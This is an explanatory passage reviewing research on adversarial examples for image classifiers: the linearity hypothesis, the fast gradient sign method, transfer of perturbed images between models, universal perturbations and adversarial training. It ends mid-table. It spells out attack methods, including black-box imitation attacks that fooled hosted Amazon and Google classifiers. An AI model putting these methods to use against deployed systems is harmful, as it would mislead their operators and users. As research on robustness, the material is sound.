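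Sigmoid networks can be trained if the designer keeps the units near the centre of the curve, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. For an input of 0.5, the sigmoid gives 0.622 and the straight line through the centre gives 0.625. For an input of 3, which is farther from the centre, they give 0.95 and 1.25. Goodfellow and colleagues say that practitioners therefore tune sigmoid networks so that the units operate mostly in the nearly straight part.

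The paper's other example is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for sequences such as speech or text that carries a memory from one step to the next. *Lecture 16*, a set of Chinese notes on a later lecture by Goodfellow, explains that an LSTM forms its new memory by adding the present contribution to the past one, and addition is linear.

A network is piecewise linear in its input but not in its weights. With two layers of one unit each and no switching, the output is w₂ × w₁ × x, so doubling x doubles the output, while doubling both weights quadruples it. *What are adversarial examples?* draws the practical consequence from the same lecture, that an attacker's search over the input is much easier than the search over the weights that training requires.

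None of this proves that a whole network is close to linear. A stack of ReLU layers is made of linear pieces, but with enough pieces it can bend as sharply as one likes. The hypothesis holds only if the pieces are large or neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. *Adversarial examples*, an entry in the online glossary ML Compiled, quotes Goodfellow as saying that "the linear pieces with non-negligible slope are much bigger than we expected". Sotoudeh and Thakur later counted thousands of pieces, which makes this hard to read literally, so networks are too linear only in a loose sense, if at all.

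### One step along the sign of the gradient

If the hypothesis is right, an attack designed for linear models should work on networks as well. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y. For a small change δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ. The second is a dot product, so choosing the best δ within an L∞ limit is the problem already solved for the linear classifier, with the input gradient in place of the weights. The answer is

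δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM.

In the three-pixel example, the input gradient is (0.475, −0.95, 0.475), so its signs are (1, −1, 1). With ε = 0.1, FGSM brightens the outer pixels and darkens the middle one, the same perturbation as before. The rise in loss predicted from the gradient is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, and the actual rise is 0.21.

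Taking the sign ignores that the middle pixel matters twice as much as its neighbours. This is right under an L∞ limit, because changing one pixel by the full ε does not reduce how much the others can change. Under an L2 limit it would, so the best first-order step would follow the gradient itself, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

FGSM needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The L-BFGS attack of the previous year needed many such passes for each of several values of the constant c. FGSM only makes the correct label less likely, whereas the L-BFGS attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label.

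Other simple methods work too. For example, the paper reports that rotating x by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produces adversarial examples, so the sign function is not essential.

### The attack on the networks of 2014

The error rates in the table are for test images altered by FGSM. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model and data | ε | Error | Confidence when wrong |
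|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, so it can fail to change the label, whereas the L-BFGS search runs until the label changes. On the maxout network, FGSM failed on about one image in ten.

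FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls, and the score is linear, so no perturbation with entries up to ε can raise the loss more than the one FGSM finds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. The perturbation is just the signs of the weights, and the researchers remark that a person looking at the pattern would not connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

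An ε of 0.25 is plainly visible on MNIST. It is a quarter of the range from black to white in every pixel, far above the precision of an 8-bit file, so the opening argument about what a camera would discard does not apply. Goodfellow and colleagues argue instead in a footnote that MNIST images are nearly binary, with each pixel meaning either "ink" or "no ink", and that a change of 0.25 still leaves it clear which one is meant. They add that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is reasonable, but it replaces a strict standard (the change is too small to record) with a looser one (the change does not confuse people), and the paper's most often quoted numbers depend on the looser one.

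It also makes them hard to compare with the earlier results. A change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 7. In the units of Szegedy and colleagues, that is a distortion of 0.25, about four times what L-BFGS needed for their sigmoid networks. The size was deliberate. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, the slides for a lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) shows three perturbations with an L2 norm of 3.96. One turns the image into a member of another class, one is random and leaves the class unchanged, and one turns the image into something that belongs to no class. Goodfellow describes 3.96 as small and adds that "we typically use 7".

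So a perturbation with a norm of 7 is large enough to turn one digit into another if it changes the right strokes. FGSM spreads the perturbation thinly over the entire image, and people can still recognize the original digit. Random noise of about the same size had caused Szegedy's sigmoid networks to misclassify about 5% of images. The networks are different, but the gap between 5% and the 89.4% error rate under FGSM is too large for that difference to matter much.

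On CIFAR-10, the ε of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. It is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation and cannot be converted directly into steps of brightness.

The picture that made the paper famous is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet. GoogLeNet, Google's convolutional network of 2014, labels it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The FGSM perturbation for ε = 0.007 looks like coloured static when magnified, and GoogLeNet labels the static alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When the static is added to the photograph, GoogLeNet labels the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow explained on KDnuggets that he and his colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers that go into the network. The change is too small to alter the 8-bit image they published, so the two printed pandas have identical pixel values.

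Unlike the MNIST digits, the panda fits the precision argument perfectly. But it is only one photograph, and GoogLeNet classified it without much confidence even before it was altered. The paper gives no error rate for ImageNet.

### Which results test linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues take the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are too linear. It is some evidence, because if the loss curved sharply within ε of an image, the gradient at the image would poorly predict the loss at the end of the step, and FGSM would often fail. The step is long at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, so FGSM could well have failed there, but it usually succeeded.

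FGSM's success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it seems. The method works as long as the loss keeps rising along the step until the label changes, which also happens with many curved functions. Any smooth function is also nearly linear over a short enough distance, so if the decision boundary is very near, one step will cross it regardless of the function's shape further out. A direct test would compare the rise in the loss that the gradient predicts with the actual rise, as in the three-pixel example. The paper doesn't make this comparison for a network.

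Goodfellow and colleagues plotted how a maxout network's scores change along the attack direction. They took a handwritten 8, computed the FGSM direction once, and followed it forwards and backwards by varying ε. The scores form piecewise linear curves, and once ε is large enough, the network gives the wrong label over a wide range of values. This counts against the hypothesis that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the only open question about linearity was how long the straight parts would be.

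A similar plot on KDnuggets shows a network's scores for an image of a car as −10 to +10 times an adversarial perturbation is added to it. Goodfellow notes that the scores change linearly "far from the data". But any network with finitely many linear pieces becomes exactly linear far enough along a straight path, because the path eventually enters its last piece. The disputed region is the stretch near the image, between zero and one times the perturbation, which takes up a twentieth of the plot's axis.

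A better test uses two images. In a linear classifier, the direction that most effectively causes errors doesn't depend on the starting image, so a perturbation made for one image should also work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues computed δ for one MNIST digit and added it to a different one. The maxout network misclassified 47.2% of the results, with an average confidence of 93.0%. If the input gradient pointed in unrelated directions at different digits, the transferred perturbation would be little better than noise, and the error should have been a few per cent. But the error was 89.4% when each digit got its own perturbation, so much of the attack's effect depends on the particular image. Goodfellow and colleagues do not say whether the two digits belonged to the same class. This matters because, even in a linear model with ten classes, a perturbation that makes a 3 look less like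 a "3" to the model need not make it misclassify a 7.

The comparison with radial basis function (RBF) networks puts the hypothesis at more risk than anything else in the paper. An RBF unit measures how far the input is from a stored centre μ, and its response dies away with the squared distance:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ))

Here β sets how fast the response falls in each direction, and it has to be negative for the response to fall. If β is the same in all directions and the unit has a confidence of 0.61 at some distance from its centre, the confidence is 0.14 at twice that distance and 0.01 at three times. A linear unit's confidence instead rises as the input moves further in the direction of its weights, whether or not there was any training data there.

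If linearity causes adversarial examples, a shallow RBF network should resist them better than a shallow linear one. With ε = 0.25, the RBF network's error rate was 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for the linear softmax classifier. Its average confidence was 60.6% on clean images but 1.2% on the adversarial images it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are fooled.

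"Immune" is too strong a word for a model that mislabels more than half of the images. The confidence figures are also not quite comparable. A softmax over ten classes must give its top class at least 10%, so a value of 1.2% can only come from a model whose outputs need not add up to 1. FGSM relies on a linear approximation, which is likely to be less accurate for a nonlinear model. Some of the drop in error rate from 99.9% to 55.4% may therefore come from a weak attack, and the paper reports no stronger attack on the RBF network. The result is still what the linear explanation predicts, and the experiment could easily have contradicted that prediction.

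Goodfellow's 2016 slides list "various non-linear units" among the defences that failed, along with dropout, weight decay and added noise. This is less favourable to the linear explanation, because replacing linear units with nonlinear ones should have helped more if linear units were the whole problem.

Noise images provide another comparison between model families. A linear model gives its most extreme answers far from the training data, so it should confidently assign classes to inputs that show nothing at all. Goodfellow and colleagues drew 10,000 random images with a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel and counted an error whenever a model trained on MNIST gave any class more than 50%:

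| Model | Error on noise | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

The RBF network's result again fits the explanation, but the other rows are harder to reconcile with it. Replacing the softmax with separate sigmoids removed almost a third of the errors, so some of them arose because softmax has no option for "none of these". The only fully linear model made far fewer errors than the deep network with softmax, though a simple account based on linearity implies that it should have made the most.

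Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network to make no errors on this kind of noise without harming its accuracy on clean digits. Inputs made by taking a gradient sign step from the noise still fooled it. The network could therefore stop being confident about random points far from the data and still be easy to fool deliberately. The noise results show that networks extrapolate badly, but provide little evidence about how they behave near a real digit.

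The remaining two experiments tested rival explanations. One was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, so averaging many networks would remove them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with a different random seed for the initial weights, the dropout and the order of the training images. When they used FGSM to attack the whole ensemble, its error was 91.1%, no better than the 89.4% of a single network. When they used it to attack only one member, the ensemble's error on the resulting images was still 87.9%.

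The ensemble's high error rules out the idea about quirks, at least for networks that differ only in their seeds. It also fits the linear explanation, since an average of linear functions is itself linear. If the twelve networks had been linear with unrelated weights, however, averaging would have cancelled much of each weight, and the ensemble's score would have moved less than a third as much as a single network's. The high error therefore shows that the networks share their sensitive directions, as expected from the paper's account of transfer. It doesn't show that they are linear, because twelve highly curved functions with the same sensitive directions would also have failed together.

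The other rival explanation was that ordinary classifiers learn to separate classes but not what real images look like. A generative model, which learns the distribution of the data, might therefore be more resistant to altered images. Most generative models of the time were hard to attack with gradients or needed a separate classifier on top, which would have made the result harder to interpret. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), which Goodfellow had helped develop in 2013, avoided both problems because it classifies through its own inference process, which is differentiable. Its error on MNIST rose from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5% on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25.

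So being generative is not enough, although the paper leaves open that some other kind of generative training might help. The experiment doesn't test the role of linearity, because nobody measured how linear the MP-DBM's response is. The MP-DBM also did worse than the maxout network, which is made entirely of linear pieces up to its softmax.

In 2014 it was unclear how far these results applied to photographs, because nearly all of the numbers came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Foveation-based Mechanisms* (2015) raised this question, pointing out that the objects in those datasets are always centred and at the same scale. It tested several ImageNet networks and found that they responded roughly linearly only to changes in the regions where they recognised an object, so the linear hypothesis held locally but not over the whole image.

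### Easy to train, easy to fool

Designers choose linear units because they train well, but if linearity also makes networks vulnerable, ease of training conflicts with resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues write that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They describe a "fundamental tension" between designing models that are linear enough to train and designing models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack.

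Their evidence for the rule comes from trying to build a network that both resists adversarial examples and generalises well. A plain RBF network resists them better but generalises badly, because it recognises an input only near one of its centres, and a shifted or tilted digit may be far from all of them. They describe the choice as a trade-off between precision and recall. A linear unit misses little but raises many false alarms because it responds to everything in a certain direction, while an RBF unit does the reverse because it responds only near one point.

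They then looked for something in between and built a range of models with quadratic units, including RBF networks with several layers. When they trained these models with stochastic gradient descent, the standard batch-by-batch method, every model that curved strongly enough to resist the attack had a high error even on its own training set.

This evidence is weaker than the rule's wording suggests. The paper gives no figures for the quadratic models and does not list the ones it tried. An unfamiliar kind of network may fail to train because the task is hard or because nobody has yet found the right initial weights and step sizes. Deep sigmoid networks also had a reputation for being untrainable until people learned how to set them up. And the paper shows only that some resistant models were hard to train, not that every model that trains easily must be easy to fool.

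Goodfellow and colleagues did not think the tension had to be permanent. They hoped for better optimisation methods that could train more nonlinear models. They also pointed to the universal approximator theorem, by which a network with a single, large enough hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. These include functions that stay constant around each training image and change only in between. A deep network can represent such a function, even if it is made of ReLUs, but a linear classifier can't, because it can't be flat around two images and still give them different scores. On this view, the fault lies in ordinary training, which rewards a network for labelling the training images correctly but not for staying constant around them, rather than in what the units can compute.

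## Why the same perturbed image fools different models, 2013 to 2017

An image altered to fool one model often fools others, even models with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. Accidents in the training of one network would not explain why a second network misclassifies the same images. A theory of adversarial examples therefore has to explain transfer as well, and Goodfellow and colleagues presented theirs as the first to do so.

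### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in 2013 with three small sigmoid networks. They trained networks A and B on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images and network C on the other half. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. All three mislabelled about 2% of ordinary test digits. For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every test digit, then gave the altered digits to the other two. The table shows how often B and C erred on digits altered to fool A. Distortion is again the L2 norm divided by √n.

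| Change to the digits | Error of B (same half, other layout) | Error of C (other half, same layout) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Perturbation for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations hardly transferred to C. The search is designed to stop just past A's decision boundary, so the image never reaches C's boundary if that is slightly further out. Making the same perturbations about 60% larger had a large effect on both networks, while noise of the same size still did almost nothing. Between networks trained on different halves, the larger perturbations caused error rates of 22% to 50%, depending on the pair. A and B, which had learned from the same images, misclassified nearly all of each other's perturbed images, so sharing training images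 mattered more than sharing a layout.

The paper's formula for the enlarged images is x + 0.1(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂, where x′ is the adversarial example. It omits a factor of √784 = 28 needed to produce the stated distortion of 0.1. As written, the formula gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 and a distortion of 0.1/√784 ≈ 0.0036, far smaller than that of x′. The error rates suggest that the experiment included the missing factor.

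In another set of results, on training images, perturbations made to fool the most heavily regularised linear classifier (distortion 0.14) caused error rates of 48% and 47% in two sigmoid networks. Noise more than twice as strong caused error rates of about 5%. The smaller perturbations (distortion 0.062) that were enough to fool the least regularised linear classifier caused error rates of only 2% and 3.9% in the two networks. The networks were thus sensitive to perturbations in directions found using a linear classifier, but only when the perturbations were large enough.

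### Aligned gradients and a reference classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer partly by the direction of the perturbation. A perturbation made for one model will also raise another model's loss if it has a positive dot product with that model's input gradient and is large enough. Adversarial examples should therefore fill broad regions, which can easily overlap between models.

A perturbation computed for one classifier can raise another's score even when some of their weights have opposite signs. For the three-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the FGSM perturbation was (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). A second classifier with weights (2, −1, −0.5) has the opposite sign on the third pixel, but the same perturbation still raises its score by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.25. The best perturbation against it with the same ε would raise its score by 0.35.

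The size of the dot product matters, though, because random noise also has a positive dot product with any given gradient half of the time, and it does very little. For a perturbation of a given length, the effect depends on the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a linear model, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.5 has to be twice as long as the shortest successful one, and a perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 has to be 20 times as long. Explaining by alignment why the same image fools different models therefore requires a reason why the gradients of separately trained models should point in similar directions.

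The linear explanation also claims that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same training set, which would explain why the same perturbed image fools them. This reference classifier ends up with roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it learns from, because learning generalises. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow illustrated this with two logistic regression models that had learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. A shared reference classifier would also explain why models often agree on which wrong label to give an adversarial example. A perturbation's alignment with the gradient of the loss doesn't explain this agreement by itself, because the loss can rise whichever wrong class a model favours.

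To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network on MNIST. They then ran a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network on the examples that had fooled the maxout network.

| | Softmax classifier | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the maxout network's wrong class, all examples | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Chose it, counting only examples that fooled both | 84.6% | 54.3% |

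Dividing the upper figures by the lower ones gives the share of examples that fooled the second model at all, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network.

The linear classifier predicted the maxout network's mistakes better than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis requires. But the RBF network, chosen because it isn't linear, still matched the maxout network's wrong class 54.3% of the time, well above the 11% expected from picking one of the nine wrong classes at random. Some digits look alike, and almost any classifier that fails to recognize a 4 may label it a 9. The RBF network also matched the softmax classifier's wrong class 53.6% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that the RBF network itself has a strong linear component. The figure could equally mean that models confuse similar digits whether or not they are linear. The paper doesn't report how often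 two maxout networks agree, which would have been a useful comparison.

MNIST is also a favourable test of the hypothesis, because a linear classifier gets more than nine digits in ten right and so already has a lot in common with a good network. Photographs are much harder for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote that the hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers, but that linear behaviour is "a major cause" of such mistakes.

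### How broad the shared region is

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues (2017) used the alignment claim to count how many mutually perpendicular perturbations can each fool a model. Suppose a perturbation of a given length works whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 1/α² such directions. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough, an attacker has up to 25 perpendicular directions to choose from.

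They constructed sets of this kind for a fully connected MNIST network, with perturbations of L2 norm up to 5, and tested each perturbation. On average, 44.28 directions fooled the network and 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper one. Random perturbations from the space these directions span fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The construction uses only the gradient at the original image, so it would have found few directions that worked if the loss curved sharply nearby. These results are strong evidence that alignment matters, at least on MNIST.

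The result was weaker for convolutional networks, with 15.18 directions on the first network and only 2.24 that transferred. Two directions out of 784 do not make a broad region, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the second network 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) looked for a shared subspace in colour images, using 264 adversarial examples for each CIFAR-10 image tested. It found some evidence of one among examples made with robustly trained networks.

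Tramèr and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples only within the region around each image where the network is exactly linear. On the shallower network, the search succeeded for 93% of the images, but only 17% of the resulting examples transferred, compared with 95% of those made with a single gradient step. On the deeper network, it found no adversarial examples within a perturbation norm of 5, although FGSM always succeeded. The perturbations that transfer well therefore extend beyond this region, so the network can be only approximately linear along them.

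Their measurements of decision boundaries help explain why enlarging the perturbations worked so well in 2013. Starting from an MNIST digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from that point. When the second network had been trained on adversarial examples as a defence, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop a perturbation of norm 5. The boundaries of different models were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, so the resemblance between models is not limited to adversarial directions.

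### One perturbation for most photographs

If a network has the same sensitive directions at every image, a single perturbation should fool it on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such perturbations for six ImageNet networks. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation δ = 0 and goes through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current δ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it to δ, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until δ fools the network on enough of the images.

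The finished perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a 255-step scale. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images, none of which the algorithm had used. A perturbation computed for one network also changed 39% to 74% of another network's labels. The one computed for VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

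To investigate why a single perturbation can fool a network on many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and computed the shortest perturbation to the decision boundary for each of many images. In a linear classifier with two classes, these perturbations all lie along one line. In CaffeNet they pointed in different directions, but most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace, with an L2 norm of 2,000, fooled the network on 38% of new images. A random perturbation from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

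This supports the claim that adversarial directions are shared between images as well as between models, but it doesn't show that the network is linear. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes could have up to 999 independent directions between classes, so a subspace of about 100 dimensions is compatible with a linear network. But a curved boundary could produce the same result if it always bends within the same subspace.

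### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Experiments on ImageNet cast doubt on the alignment claim. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly. They altered each photograph by taking one step along the gradient of one network, which changed the pixel values by a root mean square of about 23.5 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other networks then labelled only 7% to 25% of the photographs correctly, compared with 67% to 86% when the change was random noise of the same size.

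The average cosine similarity between the gradients of two networks was only 0.01 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues called the gradients almost orthogonal and concluded that the 2014 explanation of transfer, which had been tested only on small images, does not hold for ImageNet.

Nearly perpendicular gradients may not refute the alignment claim, because the perturbations were enormous compared with the smallest ones that work. Based on figures in the paper on universal perturbations, the shortest successful perturbation for a typical ImageNet photograph has an L2 norm of roughly 50, or about 0.13 steps per pixel value. A change of 23.5 steps is around 175 times as large. By the linear rule above, a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 requires a perturbation only 25 to 100 times longer than the shortest one. The rule would also explain why the much smaller perturbations that Liu and colleagues tried mostly failed.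 These were about ten times the minimum, and the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of the images correctly. This is only a rough check, because the two papers used different sets of networks.

A better objection is that there is no reason to expect the linear rule to hold over such distances. When the researchers moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's label for it changed from right to wrong and back to right more than once. This cannot happen in a linear classifier, where the images with any one label form a convex region, so a straight path that leaves the region never re-enters it. Moving the photograph in the opposite direction, which should have made the correct label safer, also soon led to errors.

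### Whether networks resemble the same linear classifier

The most direct support for a stable reference classifier comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). They divided 50,000 MNIST digits into five separate sets and trained five kinds of model on each: a deep network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models at rates above 94%, so linear classifiers evidently learn much the same weights from different data. Between deep networks, the rates were at least 49%.

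The evidence was weaker for the claim that networks resemble this linear classifier. In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 digits. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, as expected of two linear models. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples came from. If it had closely resembled the linear classifier, the linear classifier's adversarial examples should have fooled it far more often. The decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the logistic regression examples, although a tree's output is a set of flat steps rather than a linear function. The tree may simply be fragile, since it compares single pixels with thresholds and these perturbations moved pixels by up to a quarter of their range.

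None of this hinders an attacker much. The same researchers trained logistic regression models to imitate classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each. Adversarial examples made for the imitations fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94% of the time.

Photographs offer a harder test of whether models make the same mistakes, because ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image. Liu and colleagues altered images to fool VGG-16 and tested them on several networks. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, which is far more than chance and fits the reference-classifier claim. But when the researchers chose the wrong class in advance, the attack succeeded on the network it was made for, while other networks gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the images.

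If all five networks were close to one linear classifier, a perturbation that pushed one network towards "sea lion" should have pushed the others towards "sea lion" too. Mostly it did not, which is strong evidence against the strong form of the claim. A weaker form is still plausible, because perturbations made to fool four networks at once also produced the chosen label in the fifth in 11% to 46% of cases. The networks do share some class-specific directions, but an attack on a single network mostly finds directions specific to that network.

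### A case without transfer

Some perturbations can be computed without any model. Tramèr and colleagues took the average MNIST 3 and the average 7, and moved every test 3 and 7 by an L2 norm of 4 in the direction from its own average to the other. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The difference between two averages is about the simplest linear rule one can derive from the data, so its effect on the networks is good evidence that they share a linear component. The convolutional network again shared the least. In some images, the perturbation is visible as a faint trace of the other digit, so it has some meaning to people too.

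The same paper describes a task on which adversarial examples fail to transfer. A linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixels, both learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel alone indicates the class, so the linear model did not use them. The sign of their product always identifies the class, and the quadratic model learned to rely on it.

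Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary gradient perturbations and the quadratic one by flipping the signs of the two central pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. For an attack to transfer, then, the models must not only be vulnerable but also rely on the same patterns in the data. This idea is close to the rival account that Ilyas and colleagues built on non-robust features in 2019. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) mentions that account but still describes the reasons for transfer as unknown.

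*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on an image's pixels with attacks that directly change the activations inside a classifier. The pixel attacks transferred to other classifiers. The activation attacks harmed the network they were made for but showed little or no transfer, except occasionally at the first layer. Two networks receive the same pixels but can encode them internally along unrelated directions, which almost never line up by chance in a space with many dimensions. Transfer between image classifiers thus seems to depend on how they respond to the same input, as the alignment claim assumes, and not on whether they encode it similarly.

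## Training networks on adversarial examples, from 2013 onward

Ordinary training does not require a network's output to stay constant around its training images. Adversarial training is meant to fix this by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network their correct labels. If the loss is nearly linear within ε of an image, as the linear explanation holds, FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation there. A network that learns to resist FGSM should then resist every other attack of the same size, provided that training leaves the loss as linear as before. This seemed to work in 2014, but by 2017 it was clear that adversarial training often makes the loss less linear.

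### A pool for every layer

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on a mix of ordinary images and a pool of adversarial examples. They kept replacing a random part of the pool with new examples. The replacement matters because the weights change during training, so an image that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout.

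"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers collect the training images that a model gets badly wrong and give them more weight in the next round. Researchers already trained on slightly deformed copies of their images, but these copies closely resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training. Adversarial examples change during training because they are chosen to exploit the network's current weaknesses.

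The improvement appeared only when the researchers trained the network on adversarial changes to its layers' outputs as well as on altered images. For each layer, they made adversarial changes to that layer's output and used them to train all the layers above. They kept a separate pool of these examples for each layer and alternated between updating the pools and updating the weights. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than examples for the input. The paper reports the network's error on ordinary digits but does not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

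The method took a lot of computation because every example came from an L-BFGS search. If a search needs 20 gradients for each of five values of the constant c, one adversarial example takes 100 passes through the network, while ordinary training uses one pass per image. The example also soon goes out of date as the network trains. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that the amount of computation was part of the reason nobody had shown that the method could beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

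### Two losses at once

With FGSM, a new adversarial example costs one gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore dropped the pool and added the attack to the training loss itself:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM copy, with the same label y. They used α = 0.5, their first guess, which worked well enough that they did not look for a better value. For each batch, the training program computes the input gradients with the current weights, uses them to make the FGSM copies, and updates the weights using both the clean images and the copies. This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training.

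The weight update treats each perturbation as fixed because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Gradient descent therefore can't account for how the attack would change with the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks without this problem, such as small rotations of the image and steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign. These improved the network much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

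When they perturbed hidden layers, their results were the opposite of what the 2013 paper had reported. Networks whose units have no upper limit learned to produce very large activations, so that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered. The 2013 network could not do this because its sigmoid units cannot exceed 1. This was an early case of a network satisfying the training objective without becoming more robust, and more serious cases followed.

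### The exact case of logistic regression

Because FGSM is exact for logistic regression, one can write down what adversarial training does to it. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model give the label +1 the probability σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid and b the bias. The loss is then

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The function ζ, called softplus, is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

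The worst perturbation, δ = −εy·sign(w), reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the same shift as for any linear classifier. The loss under the worst perturbation is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The 2014 paper gives a slightly different formula, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)). The two agree when y = +1, but when y = −1 the paper's version also reverses the sign of ε‖w‖₁, so the attack lowers the loss. The three-pixel image from the earlier sections belongs to class B, so y = −1, and its loss is 0.64. FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises the loss to 0.85, which matches the derived formula, while the paper's formula gives 0.47. The error probably comes from the paper's preceding sentence, which gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), though this is true only for y = +1.

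The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The difference is that adversarial training puts the term inside ζ, where its effect depends on the margin. The table uses the three-pixel weights, for which ε‖w‖₁ = 0.4:

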